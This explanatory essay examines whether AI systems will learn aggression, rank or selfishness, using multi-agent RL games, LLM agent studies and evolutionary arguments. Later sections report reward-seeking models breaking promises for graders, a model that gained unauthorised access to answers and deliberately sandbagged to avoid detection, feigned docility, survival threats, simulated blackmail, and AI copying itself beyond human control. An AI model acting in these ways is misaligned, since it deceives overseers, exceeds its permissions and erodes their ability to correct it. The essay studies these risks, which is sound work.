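In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and colleagues gave agents an orchard they could destroy. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing an apple if more than four apples remain close by, 5% if three or four remain, and 1% if one or two remain. If none remain, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode. As in Gathering, an agent can use a beam to remove a rival for a time (25 steps here) but earns no reward for doing so.

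For about the first 900 episodes, the agents learned to find apples faster. They quickly stopped using the beam because they found no benefit in it. Then they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. After about 1,500 episodes, they started using the beam again. At first they used it when apples were very scarce, to stop a rival from taking an apple they could have had. Later they also used it when apples were increasingly plentiful.

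This sequence is better evidence of motive than the final rate of fire. Agents with a built-in urge to attack would presumably have kept firing during the first 900 episodes, but these agents stopped when attacking gained them nothing and resumed when it became useful.

The fighting also helped preserve the apple supply, because an agent that is out of the game can't eat. More apples survived to seed new ones, and the total harvest rose slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues ran the experiment without the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the end. The group did best when seven agents didn't use the beam and the others did. But each agent earned more by using the beam whatever the rest did, so the only stable outcome was for all of them to use it.

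In another version, only one agent in twelve had a beam. It learned to keep the others out of a small territory, where it left enough apples for more to grow. It collected more than the others, which stripped most of the remaining map. It received no reward for holding land, but a patch that one agent can defend is worth conserving because the apples it leaves will still be there later.

Walls made defence easier. When all twelve agents had beams and the orchard was divided into rooms with one entrance each, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the reward for a long time. On a map where one room was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up. Learning first gave no such advantage on maps with several entrances or no walls. How easily a patch can be guarded also matters for animals.

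### Rank in Chicken Coop

Neither experiment showed whether particular agents would learn to give way to particular others. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using a six-agent version of the Hawk-Dove game called Chicken Coop. In each round, the agents pair off at random and each plays hawk or dove. An agent observes only a number that identifies its opponent.

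| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −10 | 5 |
| Dove | −2 | 0 |

Rachum and colleagues trained 300 separate populations with a standard reinforcement learning method. The agents settled into stable ranks, and in a typical pair one agent nearly always played hawk and the other dove.

A settled rank raises the average payoff because it keeps both agents in a pair from playing hawk at once. Suppose there is no rank, and all agents play hawk with the same probability p, whoever they meet. Hawk averages −10p + 5(1 − p) and dove averages −2p. These are equal when p is 5/13, or about 38%, and each agent then averages about −0.77. In a pair with a settled rank, the higher-ranked agent plays hawk and gets 5 while the other plays dove and gets −2, an average of 1.5.

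In a straight ranking of six, an agent's average payoff depends on how many of the other five it dominates.

| Opponents dominated | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.6 |
| 0 | −2.0 |

Only the lowest agent does worse than the −0.77 it would average without ranks. It stays at the bottom because every opponent plays hawk against it, and playing hawk in return would lower its payoff from −2 to −10. No agent needs a desire for rank. Agents that have learned which opponents give way earn more by playing hawk against them, and these separate habits produce the hierarchy.

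Which agent ends up on top seems to be a matter of chance. Rachum and colleagues found 248 distinct hierarchies in the 300 populations, and none appeared more than three times. Six agents can be ranked in a line in 720 ways, and 300 random picks from these would give about 245 different rankings on average.

However, the hierarchies were much more orderly than chance would produce. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C, and C dominating A. If a coin toss had decided each of the 15 pairs, about 98% of hierarchies would have contained one. One likely reason is that each agent uses the same network against every opponent, so learning to play hawk against one makes it more likely to play hawk against others. Biologists have found a similar winner effect in animals.

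To test whether agents had to recognise one another, Rachum and colleagues sometimes replaced the opponent's number with a random one. The more often they did this, the weaker the dominance relationships became. This fits the earlier explanation of animal rank, which also depends on recognition. Agents that couldn't recognise anyone could still divide into two permanent hawks and four permanent doves, which is also stable with these payoffs. But the two hawks would fight whenever they met, and the average payoff across all six agents would be only about 0.13.

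Rank could also pass to agents that had played no part in establishing it. Rachum and colleagues placed agents from a trained population among untrained newcomers and gave each newcomer the number of an agent it replaced. The experienced agents played hawk against some numbers and dove against others, so a newcomer learned to fight or yield according to its number. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, a median of 80% of the relationships among the newcomers matched those in the original population, compared with about 50% expected by chance. An agent could therefore acquire its rank from what earlier members of its group had learned, without the group having evolved.

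Rachum and colleagues compared their agents with real animals. In 14 groups of four, hens tended to keep their rank, high or low, as the agents did in Chicken Coop. In 20 groups of twelve male mice, cycles were least likely to involve the top and bottom ranks, as in the simulation. The resemblance to mice is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers chose the learning rate that made the simulation most like the mice.

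The payoffs also favour rank, because a hawk and a dove get 3 between them while two doves get nothing. Taking turns at hawk would give both agents the same average of 1.5, but an agent that observes only its opponent's number cannot tell whose turn it is. People who play the same opponent repeatedly have more ways to share. Chicken Coop therefore shows that rank can develop in agents with no ancestors, but it does not show that learning agents would choose rank if they could take turns.

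### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

The agents in Gathering and the commons used neural networks that were tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units each. Researchers still use games of this kind, and *SocialJax*, a 2025 software suite, includes nine of them. More recently, researchers have removed the weapon and replaced the small networks with language models.

Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, trained two deep Q-networks to cross each other's path on a grid. Each agent received a reward for reaching the opposite side, a large penalty for a collision, and a small penalty for every step. Neither had a beam to fire at the other. One agent went straight across while the other stepped aside or waited, even though they started from equivalent positions and could have shared the work of avoiding a collision.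 The agent that found the reward first became the one that went straight, because by the time the other learned to cross, its safest course was to keep out of the way.

One agent can learn to press its claim and another to yield even if neither is given a weapon. But the penalty for a crash partly takes the place of a weapon, because it makes going straight a threat. The agent that yields also loses only a little time, so this kind of dominance involves very little aggression.

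Language models are a less clean test because they learned from text written by humans, who did evolve. They can still show what more capable agents do with the same payoffs. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to play Gathering. Ten agents ran the same program, and the model that wrote it revised it three times after seeing the results.

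When a model was given only the average reward per agent, it wrote programs that divided the orchard into strips and included an elaborate combat system. These programs always took a finishing shot, chased wounded opponents up to eight squares away, and fired on any rival within two squares. When the model was also given measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, its programs divided the orchard according to which agent could reach each spot first, and no agent ever fired.

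All ten agents ran the same code, and the model's task was to raise their average reward, so a program that shot a rival was shooting a copy of itself. The combat was therefore a mistake, not a selfish strategy that the programs gave up when they learned to cooperate. The mistake was fairly small, because the average harvest hardly differed between the two kinds of feedback, at 3.47 against 3.53 apples per step for Claude and 4.58 against 4.59 for Gemini.

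The models were also given hints both for and against fighting. Their instructions described the beam and supplied a ready-made function for "exploitative" action, but the definition of the peace measure counted less beaming as higher peace. The combat may therefore have come from the instructions or from human writing about similar games, rather than from anything the models learned about the payoffs.

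In a follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), another AI system redesigned the instructions and tools that the models used to write these programs. All four Gathering runs ended with agents dividing the territory and sharing the apples almost equally. Gallego says that using one program for every agent turns the dilemma into a problem of joint planning. A test of selfish rivalry needs agents with separate interests.

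*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave five language-model agents separate interests in a successor to the commons game. The agents harvested a shared orchard, and each scored only for what it ate. They couldn't communicate, but each could keep notes from one trial to the next. Each could also use a beam to send a rival back to a starting point and freeze it for 12 steps, which earned the attacker nothing. The study tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, mostly in teams of copies of one model.

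Every team used up the orchard before the trial ended. Claude Opus 5.5 made it last longest because its agents worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow. But from the third trial on, nearly all of them concluded that holding back was pointless, since the others would take whatever they left. In a mixed team, where one of the five agents was Claude, the orchard ran out as fast as it did for the other models, and Claude's agent wrote, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast."

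Hobbes described the same change in people with greedier neighbours. But overharvesting isn't aggression, and the main results measure how long the orchard lasted, not how often agents used the beam. No team preserved even one patch for a whole trial, whereas the lone agent with a beam generally did in 2017. That agent had thousands of episodes to learn from, while the language models had five trials.

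Language models may also acquire rank differently from the agents in Chicken Coop, which have to learn from their losses what an opponent's number means. A language model's training text already includes a great deal about how juniors behave. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a model given junior status deferred to its partner in 59% of trials, and one given senior status deferred in 24%.

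### What the designers supplied

Leibo, Perolat and their colleagues gave agents a working beam to fire at each other and apples that could run short. They rewarded each agent only for its own harvest, not for attacks. Firing took time but had no other direct drawback, and no police or owner punished it afterwards. The agents couldn't talk, trade or promise anything. Under these conditions, it is not very surprising that they learned to shoot.

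LeCun could fairly reply that designers who build a world where shooting helps agents earn reward have in effect built in the shooting, but this would make his claim that machines will want domination only if people hardwire it much weaker. "Hardwiring" would then cover every case in which people set a goal and the surroundings make aggression a good way to achieve it, including the coffee robot. Designers might create such a situation without noticing, because the reward isn't defined in terms of rivals. In the commons experiment, anyone who checked the agents after 900 episodes would have found them peaceful.

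The experiments settle only part of the dispute. They show that natural selection isn't necessary for attacks, defended territory or rank, since trial and error can produce all of them from random weights. How often it will do so outside these games depends on how often AI systems compete for something scarce, can remove rivals, and gain more by removing them than by making a deal.

AI agents can be expected to compete for some scarce resources, and *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) gives charging slots, network capacity and priority in traffic as examples. In its experiments, reinforcement learning and a greater variety of models made dangerous overloads more likely when the resource was scarce, but brought them close to zero when it was abundant. Scarcity had a similar effect in Gathering, but an overload is a failure to coordinate and doesn't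 require any agent to attack another.

Agents that can negotiate may behave differently from those in Gathering, which could do little about a rival except compete with it, avoid it or shoot it. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), AI agents with separate deadlines had to share a computing resource while they worked through a series of programming tasks. They developed informal rules based on reputation, reciprocity and precedent, and sometimes gave up an immediate advantage to keep an earlier agreement. This is roughly what we would expect from Fearon's bargaining argument, because the agents could make offers and would meet again.

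## Whether training and market competition act like natural selection

The agents in Gathering learned to attack although they had no ancestors. Zador and LeCun's premise that AI systems have no evolutionary history may also be wrong about the systems people use. Companies release models, keep what works and build successors from it. If that counts as natural selection, AI systems have a short evolutionary history and might acquire an animal's motives the way animals did.

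### Hendrycks's argument

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals in a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit whatever made the difference. None of the conditions requires genes, so they can apply to languages or machines. If any condition fails, the process stops. Most computer viruses, for example, spread at different rates but copy themselves exactly, so they have no source of new variants.

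Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competing AI systems will meet all three conditions. Many models exist, some do better than others, and developers carry successful features into the next version, as OpenAI did between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks selection usually favours selfishness. Animals mainly help relatives and those that can return the favour, and humans may be neither related to machines that surpass them in everything nor able to return their favours.

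Hendrycks expects competition to drive the selection of AI agents. He argues that companies and armies that hand more decisions to machines beat cautious rivals, so people gradually give up control. People also adopt whichever agents get the best results, and he expects these agents to deceive people, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, calls traits selfish if they expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI system can be selfish without having any motive, for example by helping people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors, or by becoming too useful to switch off. Neither involves attacking anyone, so the natural selection argument needs a further step to get from selfishness to aggression.

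### Selection by breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which a population can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the clearest cases, changes are small and random, each individual inherits from one or two parents, and nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. AI development differs in all these respects. Engineers redesign large parts of a system at once, companies borrow one another's ideas, and people decide which systems to copy and release.

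Boudry and Friederich think human choice matters most. Lewontin's definition covers selection by breeders as well as selection in the wild, and Hendrycks sets the difference aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. The difference greatly affects what a population becomes, even though it doesn't affect whether the population evolves. Many breeders have selected dogs for meekness and obedience, and people often kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least stop it from breeding.

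They therefore compare AI development to domestication, in which humans control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by that test, since most choose their own mates. AI systems count as domesticated as long as people decide which ones to launch, change or withdraw. But a domesticated animal isn't necessarily safe. Some breeders have selected fighting dogs for viciousness, and an army could do the same with AI weapons. If the comparison holds, predicting whether AI systems will be aggressive requires knowing what the people selecting them want and can detect.

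*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a popular account of the argument, points out that domestication has limits. Cattle, sheep and pigs still kick and struggle when distressed, because thousands of years of breeding have not removed the survival instinct of their wild ancestors. A network that starts from random weights has no such instinct to remove, though a model pretrained on human text may start with something like one.

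### The fox experiment

The best-known experiment on domestication began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. Lyudmila Trut, who later ran the project, described it in American Scientist in 1999. Belyaev began with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. The staff did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any change in tameness would come from inheritance. Starting when a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand each month while trying to stroke it. Usually no more than 5% of males and about 20% of females bred.

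The tamest foxes, which Trut called the elite, whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. They made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth and 70 to 80% by the late 1990s. Researchers at the same institute bred a separate line for aggression towards people. Foxes under the same kind of human control became friendlier or fiercer depending on which ones people chose to breed, as Boudry and Friederich would expect.

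The tame foxes also changed in ways that nobody had selected for. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, mention spotted coats, floppy ears, curled tails and shorter, wider snouts, all within a few generations. Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed this account in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They traced the founding foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the nineteenth century, and argued that some of the supposed side effects were already present there. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that breeding a wild animal for tameness gives it floppy ears. The criticism does much less to weaken the finding that selection made the foxes tamer.

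### Competition between companies

Breeders can reject a vicious puppy, but a company competing with rivals may feel unable to reject a ruthless AI agent that makes money. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has not made every dangerous technology more dangerous. Flying and nuclear power became much safer because customers, regulators and courts punished companies for accidents. The airline Pan Am, for example, went bankrupt partly because of legal settlements after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed its poor security.

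Market competition could spread deceptive AI agents even if nobody wants them, as long as buyers look only at earnings. Suppose companies use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. An honest agent earns 100 in each round, and a deceptive one earns 110 by misleading the suppliers. If a tenth of companies start with deceptive agents, and the use of each type grows in proportion to its earnings, deceptive agents have 22% of the market after ten rounds and 55% after 25.

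Now suppose companies catch some of the deceptive agents in each round and stop using them. If they catch more than one in eleven, the deceptive type becomes rarer, because its growth no longer makes up for its losses. Hendrycks's prediction therefore fails in this market if buyers inspect their agents even moderately well and stop using the deceptive ones they catch.

However, buyers may not mind an agent's aggression if it harms someone else. Airline passengers are on the plane when it crashes, but when an agent is aggressive towards a supplier, the supplier bears the loss and the company that chose the agent gains. Boudry argues that even hostile states would not want AI systems that turn on their makers. He is probably right, but a system could still be gentle with its owner and aggressive towards everyone else. Protecting outsiders would take laws or liability rules that make the owner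 pay for the harm.

Boudry and Friederich admit that regulating AI is harder than regulating aircraft. AI has so many uses that nobody can list all the ways it might fail, and engineers understand little of what happens inside a neural network. They answer that breeders shaped animals and crops for centuries without knowing about genes. That is a fair point, but they also mention a case where breeding went wrong, when it reactivated a dormant gene and made potatoes poisonous.

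### How training differs from natural selection

Something like selection also happens within a single training run. Reinforcement learning usually uses gradient descent, which changes a network's weights in small steps to favour its better-rewarded attempts. Conversely, *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection* (McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues, 2026) treats selection as a learning process through which a population gains information about its environment.

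Natural selection and reinforcement learning act on different things. In natural selection, less successful animals leave fewer offspring. Reinforcement learning usually compares attempts by the same network. Training makes poor attempts less likely, but it improves the network that made them instead of eliminating it.

| Process | What varies | What carries over | What determines success |
|---|---|---|---|
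| Natural selection | Animals | Genes | Number of offspring |
| Fox breeding | Foxes | Genes | The breeder's choice |
| Reinforcement learning | Attempts by a network | Changes to its weights | Reward |
| Market competition | Models and products | Designs, data and sometimes weights | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

Natural selection favoured survival in every generation of an animal's ancestors, but training favours it only if the task rewards it. A model trained on maths problems gets no extra reward for continuing to run after it answers. But an agent in the game Gathering couldn't collect apples while it was out of play, so its reward depended on staying in.

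Training can produce something that resembles an evolved drive, because a habit that earned reward on average can persist even if the agent never calculates its benefit. This supports Turner's objection that drives could have a source other than evolution. LeCun has a stronger case when he doubts that machines will have the same drives as animals, since most training tasks offer no mates or rank.

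### Traits that nobody rewarded

A trait can spread during training even if the reward has nothing to do with it. Soubki and colleagues show that an equation from evolutionary biology, published by George Price in 1970, describes how this happens. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, such as 1 if it contains a threat and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the factor by which one training update changes that answer's probability. For a trait that anyone can read off the answer itself, the change in its average level is Cov(ω, s), the covariance of the two. (Traits inside the network need a second term, because an update can change how much of the trait goes with a given answer.)

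Suppose 20% of a model's answers in a negotiation contain a threat. If an update makes these answers 1.2 times as likely and the rest 0.95 times as likely, the share with threats rises to 24%. The covariance between containing a threat and the factor by which an answer's likelihood changes is 0.04, which equals that rise. The reward may have been for closing deals, and the answers with threats may have closed more of them for an unrelated reason, such as being longer. But if none of the answers contains a threat, the covariance is zero and threats can't spread.

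Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each question came with a user's hint, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test, but when the training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, the models ended up ignoring hints. A hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess among four options, so following it brought no extra reward. The equation's estimates of the change in the hints' influence were within about 0.03 of the measured values, on a scale where 1 means the hint always decides the answer.

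Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that the equation describes changes after they happen rather than forecasting them. It also gives no reason to expect aggression in particular. The trait that spread in this experiment was deference to the user, which is closer to yielding than to dominance.

### Seeking reward

Developers train models on many kinds of task, and this variety affects which strategies spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, describes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader (the process that scores its answers) will reward, and does that. *Physics of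 RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which more varied training can make reward-seeking outcompete other strategies even if it starts out very rare.

Training in varied environments could favour reward-seeking over specialised habits. Suppose each training round multiplies the weight of every strategy that works in that round's environment by 1.01. Suppose also that each environment has a specialised habit that works only there and starts with 1,000 times the weight of reward-seeking. After 1,000 rounds in one environment, the habit still has 1,000 times the weight, because both have grown equally. If the 1,000 rounds are split evenly over ten environments, each habit works in only 100 rounds and grows 2.7-fold. Reward-seeking works in all 1,000 and grows about 21,000-fold, so it ends with nearly eight times the weight of each habit.

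A general tendency to attack would spread only if attacking worked in many environments. Most maths and programming tasks contain no rival to harm, so they don't reward aggression. A habit of resisting shutdown would likewise develop only if something threatened to stop the model during some tasks. A habit of getting round obstacles would help with many more tasks, and could be dangerous if an obstacle were later a person.

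*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run aimed at capability, without safety training. A reward-seeking model and an honest one behave alike whenever the grader rewards honesty, so the researchers couldn't tell them apart just by watching them. They therefore trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish a programming task.

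| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 programming tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the later versions had not simply become more obedient to whatever they had read. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

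Breaking a promise to finish a task is a serious failure but not an attack, and the experiment gives no sign that training had spread a wish to fight or dominate. A reward-seeker's conduct depends on what it thinks the grader wants, so it would be gentle under a grader that rewarded gentleness and could be aggressive under one that rewarded winning by any means. Højmark and colleagues warn that in an extreme case it might try to seize control of the reward process. If it harmed people to do so, its motive would be instrumental, as with the coffee robot.

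Developers can also reward the traits they want, as the fox breeders did. OpenAI devoted a small share of an otherwise ordinary training mixture to rewarding beneficial traits, and reports that the model's alignment improved well beyond the examples it had trained on. This is evidence for Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication if the good behaviour doesn't depend on who is watching.

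### Feigned docility

A capable AI system, unlike Belyaev's foxes, might work out what its developers are selecting for and act tame only in order to be selected. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide selfish motives only if it already had them, so pretence can't explain how selection made it selfish. They add that in a truly Darwinian process, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

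They are right that pretence doesn't explain where selfishness comes from. But a system needn't be selfish to behave well only under certain conditions. The late version of o3 usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty and usually broke it otherwise. That requires sensitivity to the grader, which ordinary training seems to have increased, but not a prior wish to survive or rule.

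Concealment can also spread without any intention to deceive, as camouflage does among moths. In the negotiation example, companies that catch 20% of deceptive agents drive them out, since 110 × 0.8 is only 88. A variant caught 5% of the time keeps 104.5 and spreads. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) similarly argues that selection in a sandbox where only the task matters favours an agent that always puts the task first, whatever objectives its designers gave it, because selection acts only on what the agent does.

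Boudry and Friederich also seem too confident that developers would notice. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly earns as much as an honest model, so training can't penalise it. They also cite Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, and it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic caught this, but that doesn't show how many other cases it missed.

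Some of this falls outside natural selection as Boudry and Friederich define it, and they say that their argument doesn't rule out other kinds of catastrophic deception. The possibility of such deception makes the comparison with domestication less reassuring, because breeders can select for real tameness only if their tests distinguish it from imitation.

### Systems that copy themselves

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could favour AI systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. This could happen if systems escaped human control over their copying, much as domestic animals can go feral, and then competed for computing time and money over many generations. Writing the paper made Boudry more worried about evolutionary dangers and Friederich less worried, though Friederich still worries about other routes to disaster.

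Digital copies are usually exact, so AI systems that escaped human control would also need a source of variation before natural selection could act on them. Capable systems might plan their own changes, which Boudry and Friederich think is more likely than leaving those changes to chance. In that case, the systems' goals would shape the result more than blind selection would.

Blind selection can also favor restraint, as it does in many animals that risk injury when they fight. But a program with backups elsewhere may lose much less when a rival deletes one copy. In the earlier Hawk-Dove example, where the prize is worth 4, hawks would go from 40% of the population to all of it if losing a copy subtracted only 2 instead of 10. Programs that copy themselves could therefore evolve to fight more readily than animals do, unless retaliation could reach all their copies or they found a way to make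 deals.

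## Human text as a source of aggression in language models

In 2019 Russell, LeCun and Zador argued about two possible sources of aggression in machines, built-in drives and reasoning about a goal. They didn't consider that a machine might copy aggression from people. A language model learns from novels, histories, court reports and online quarrels, written by people whose tempers and interest in rank come from natural selection. It also learns from many stories about machines that turn on their makers.

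### From predicting text to playing a character

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses a story to explain why this teaches the model more than grammar. In the story, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue it plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. The pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had David write a lukewarm reference that ruined Linda's chances. David's reference is a minor act of proactive aggression, which the model could write without having a rival of its own.

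Marks and colleagues use the term "personas" for the characters a model learns to portray, including real people, fictional people and fictional machines. A chatbot is a model that continues a script in which one speaker is a user and the other is an AI assistant. Even a model with no post-training will write passable lines for the assistant if the script begins with examples of helpful answers. On this account, post-training mostly changes what sort of character the assistant is.

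The account explains some otherwise bizarre results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Someone who secretly adds security holes to other people's software is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made the model more likely to behave like a malicious assistant.

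Suppose a model starts with a 98% probability that the assistant is a conscientious programmer and a 2% probability that it is a saboteur. The programmer leaves an unrequested security hole in 1% of tasks, and the saboteur does so in 50%. One answer with such a hole raises the probability of the saboteur to about 51%, and a second raises it to 98%. But if the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have written it and the probabilities wouldn't have changed. Marks and colleagues report that adding such a request to the training prompts prevents the wider misbehaviour. They compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising one for playing a bully in the school play. However, they think that treating all post-training as an update of this kind goes somewhat too far.

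Researchers also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controlled this wider misbehaviour. Strengthening the pattern made the misbehaviour more common, and suppressing it made it less common. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Training on bad examples therefore seems to have brought out a villainous character that the model could already portray.

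Imitating human text might even produce something that works like an evolved drive. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to a commentary from Stanford's Luo Lab, the model began to cheat in one test when the researchers increased the activity corresponding to desperation. This suggests that an internal state learned largely from human writing can change what a model does, as anger or fear can in an animal. However, cheating isn't an attack, and the experiment doesn't show that the model felt anything.

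Marks and colleagues worry about resentment for a similar reason. Human writing often depicts mistreated people taking revenge, so a model that portrays an assistant as believing people have mistreated it may also portray the assistant as vengeful and have it sabotage its developer.

Stories about AI supply further characters, such as HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In one test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and began its private reasoning with a remark about not revealing a secret goal. The model gave the goal as "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal. It comes from Bostrom's thought experiment warning about AI, so the model was repeating an example from human writing.

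### Portraying a motive and having one

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use the game of twenty questions to illustrate the difference between portraying a motive and having one. A person answering the questions chooses an object and sticks to it, but a language model can give answers that fit its earlier ones without ever choosing an object. If the guesser gives up and has the model generate its final reply several times, it may name a different object each time. Shanahan and colleagues think a model treats its character in much the same way. It maintains a range of possible characters rather than committing to one, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on.

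In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Shanahan and colleagues say that the model was producing what a threatened character might say, and that there was "no-one at home" who needed to survive. An animal has one body to protect, but a model playing a frightened AI might try to protect its servers, the program that serves all its current users, or only the current conversation, depending on what that conversation had led it to treat as itself.

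Some evidence that models imitate human text comes from tracing their answers back to training passages. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimates how much each passage contributed to a particular answer. When a model objected to being shut down, one influential passage was a story about a man dying of thirst while a snake watches him. If the model had reasoned that survival would serve some goal, one might expect passages about complex plans to be influential, but the researchers found none that were. They caution that a general planning ability could draw slightly on very many passages, so that none would stand out. The study also covered only pretrained models, and later reinforcement learning might teach more planning.

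If a model is playing a part, its behaviour should change when only the story changes. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which GPT-4o attacked another agent in 83.3% of trials when resources ran out, but in 16.7% when its instructions called the situation a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials either way. GPT-4o's result is consistent with role-play, although a person with a real wish to survive would also fight less hard in a game.

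Whether an agent's aggression is real or role-played may not matter to the victim. Someone who sends money to a fraudulent account still loses it if the agent was only playing a swindler. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a model with tools and a role-played survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a person under severe threat. Boudry and Mitchell both doubt that language models want to survive, but they agree that role-play can be dangerous. In the Human Progress essay, Boudry says that Claude was continuing a plot about corporate intrigue in a case of simulated blackmail, but he still wouldn't give today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that a role-playing system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects.

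The difference matters more to someone trying to prevent the harm. A motive that belongs to a character may disappear if the model takes up a different character, so new instructions or new training stories could remove it. A goal that the model pursues in every character it plays would be harder to remove.

### Heylighen's argument

Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, also starts from the fact that language models learn from people, but he finds it reassuring. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that values come from the need to stay alive. A living body dies if it stops rebuilding itself, so selection gave animals quick ways to tell good from bad, such as a dislike of bitter berries that might be poisonous. Human values, including the drive for dominance, are a large and often inconsistent collection of such responses and others that people learn.

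A language model has no need to sustain itself. If the electricity fails, it stops and does nothing to restore the supply. Users provide its goals, and developers select it for being useful, so Heylighen expects models to be submissive and even to flatter people, rather than dominate them. Di Paolo argues similarly, but Heylighen adds that, in place of drives, models have preferences absorbed from text. A model that has to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly write that it is wrong, because that is what people write.

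Heylighen therefore rejects the implication of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that intelligence and goals are independent in language models. (Boudry accepts a version of the thesis, and uses it to argue that an intelligent machine needn't have any ambitions.) Heylighen thinks a model learns facts and values together from the same sentences. He argues that if someone asked it to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it would draw on what people have written about factories, and that there is zero probability it would suggest human flesh as a raw material.

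Heylighen also argues that the limits of computation count against instrumental convergence. With about 30 possible moves at each turn, a 60-turn game of chess can go in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways. There are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. No computer could score them all. An agent can't examine everything that might turn out to be relevant, which philosophers and AI researchers call the frame problem. People cope because their many values direct their attention to what matters. Heylighen argues that an agent that cared only about paperclips would lack this guidance and could never list every obstacle to its plans, from termites to sunspots, let alone remove them all.

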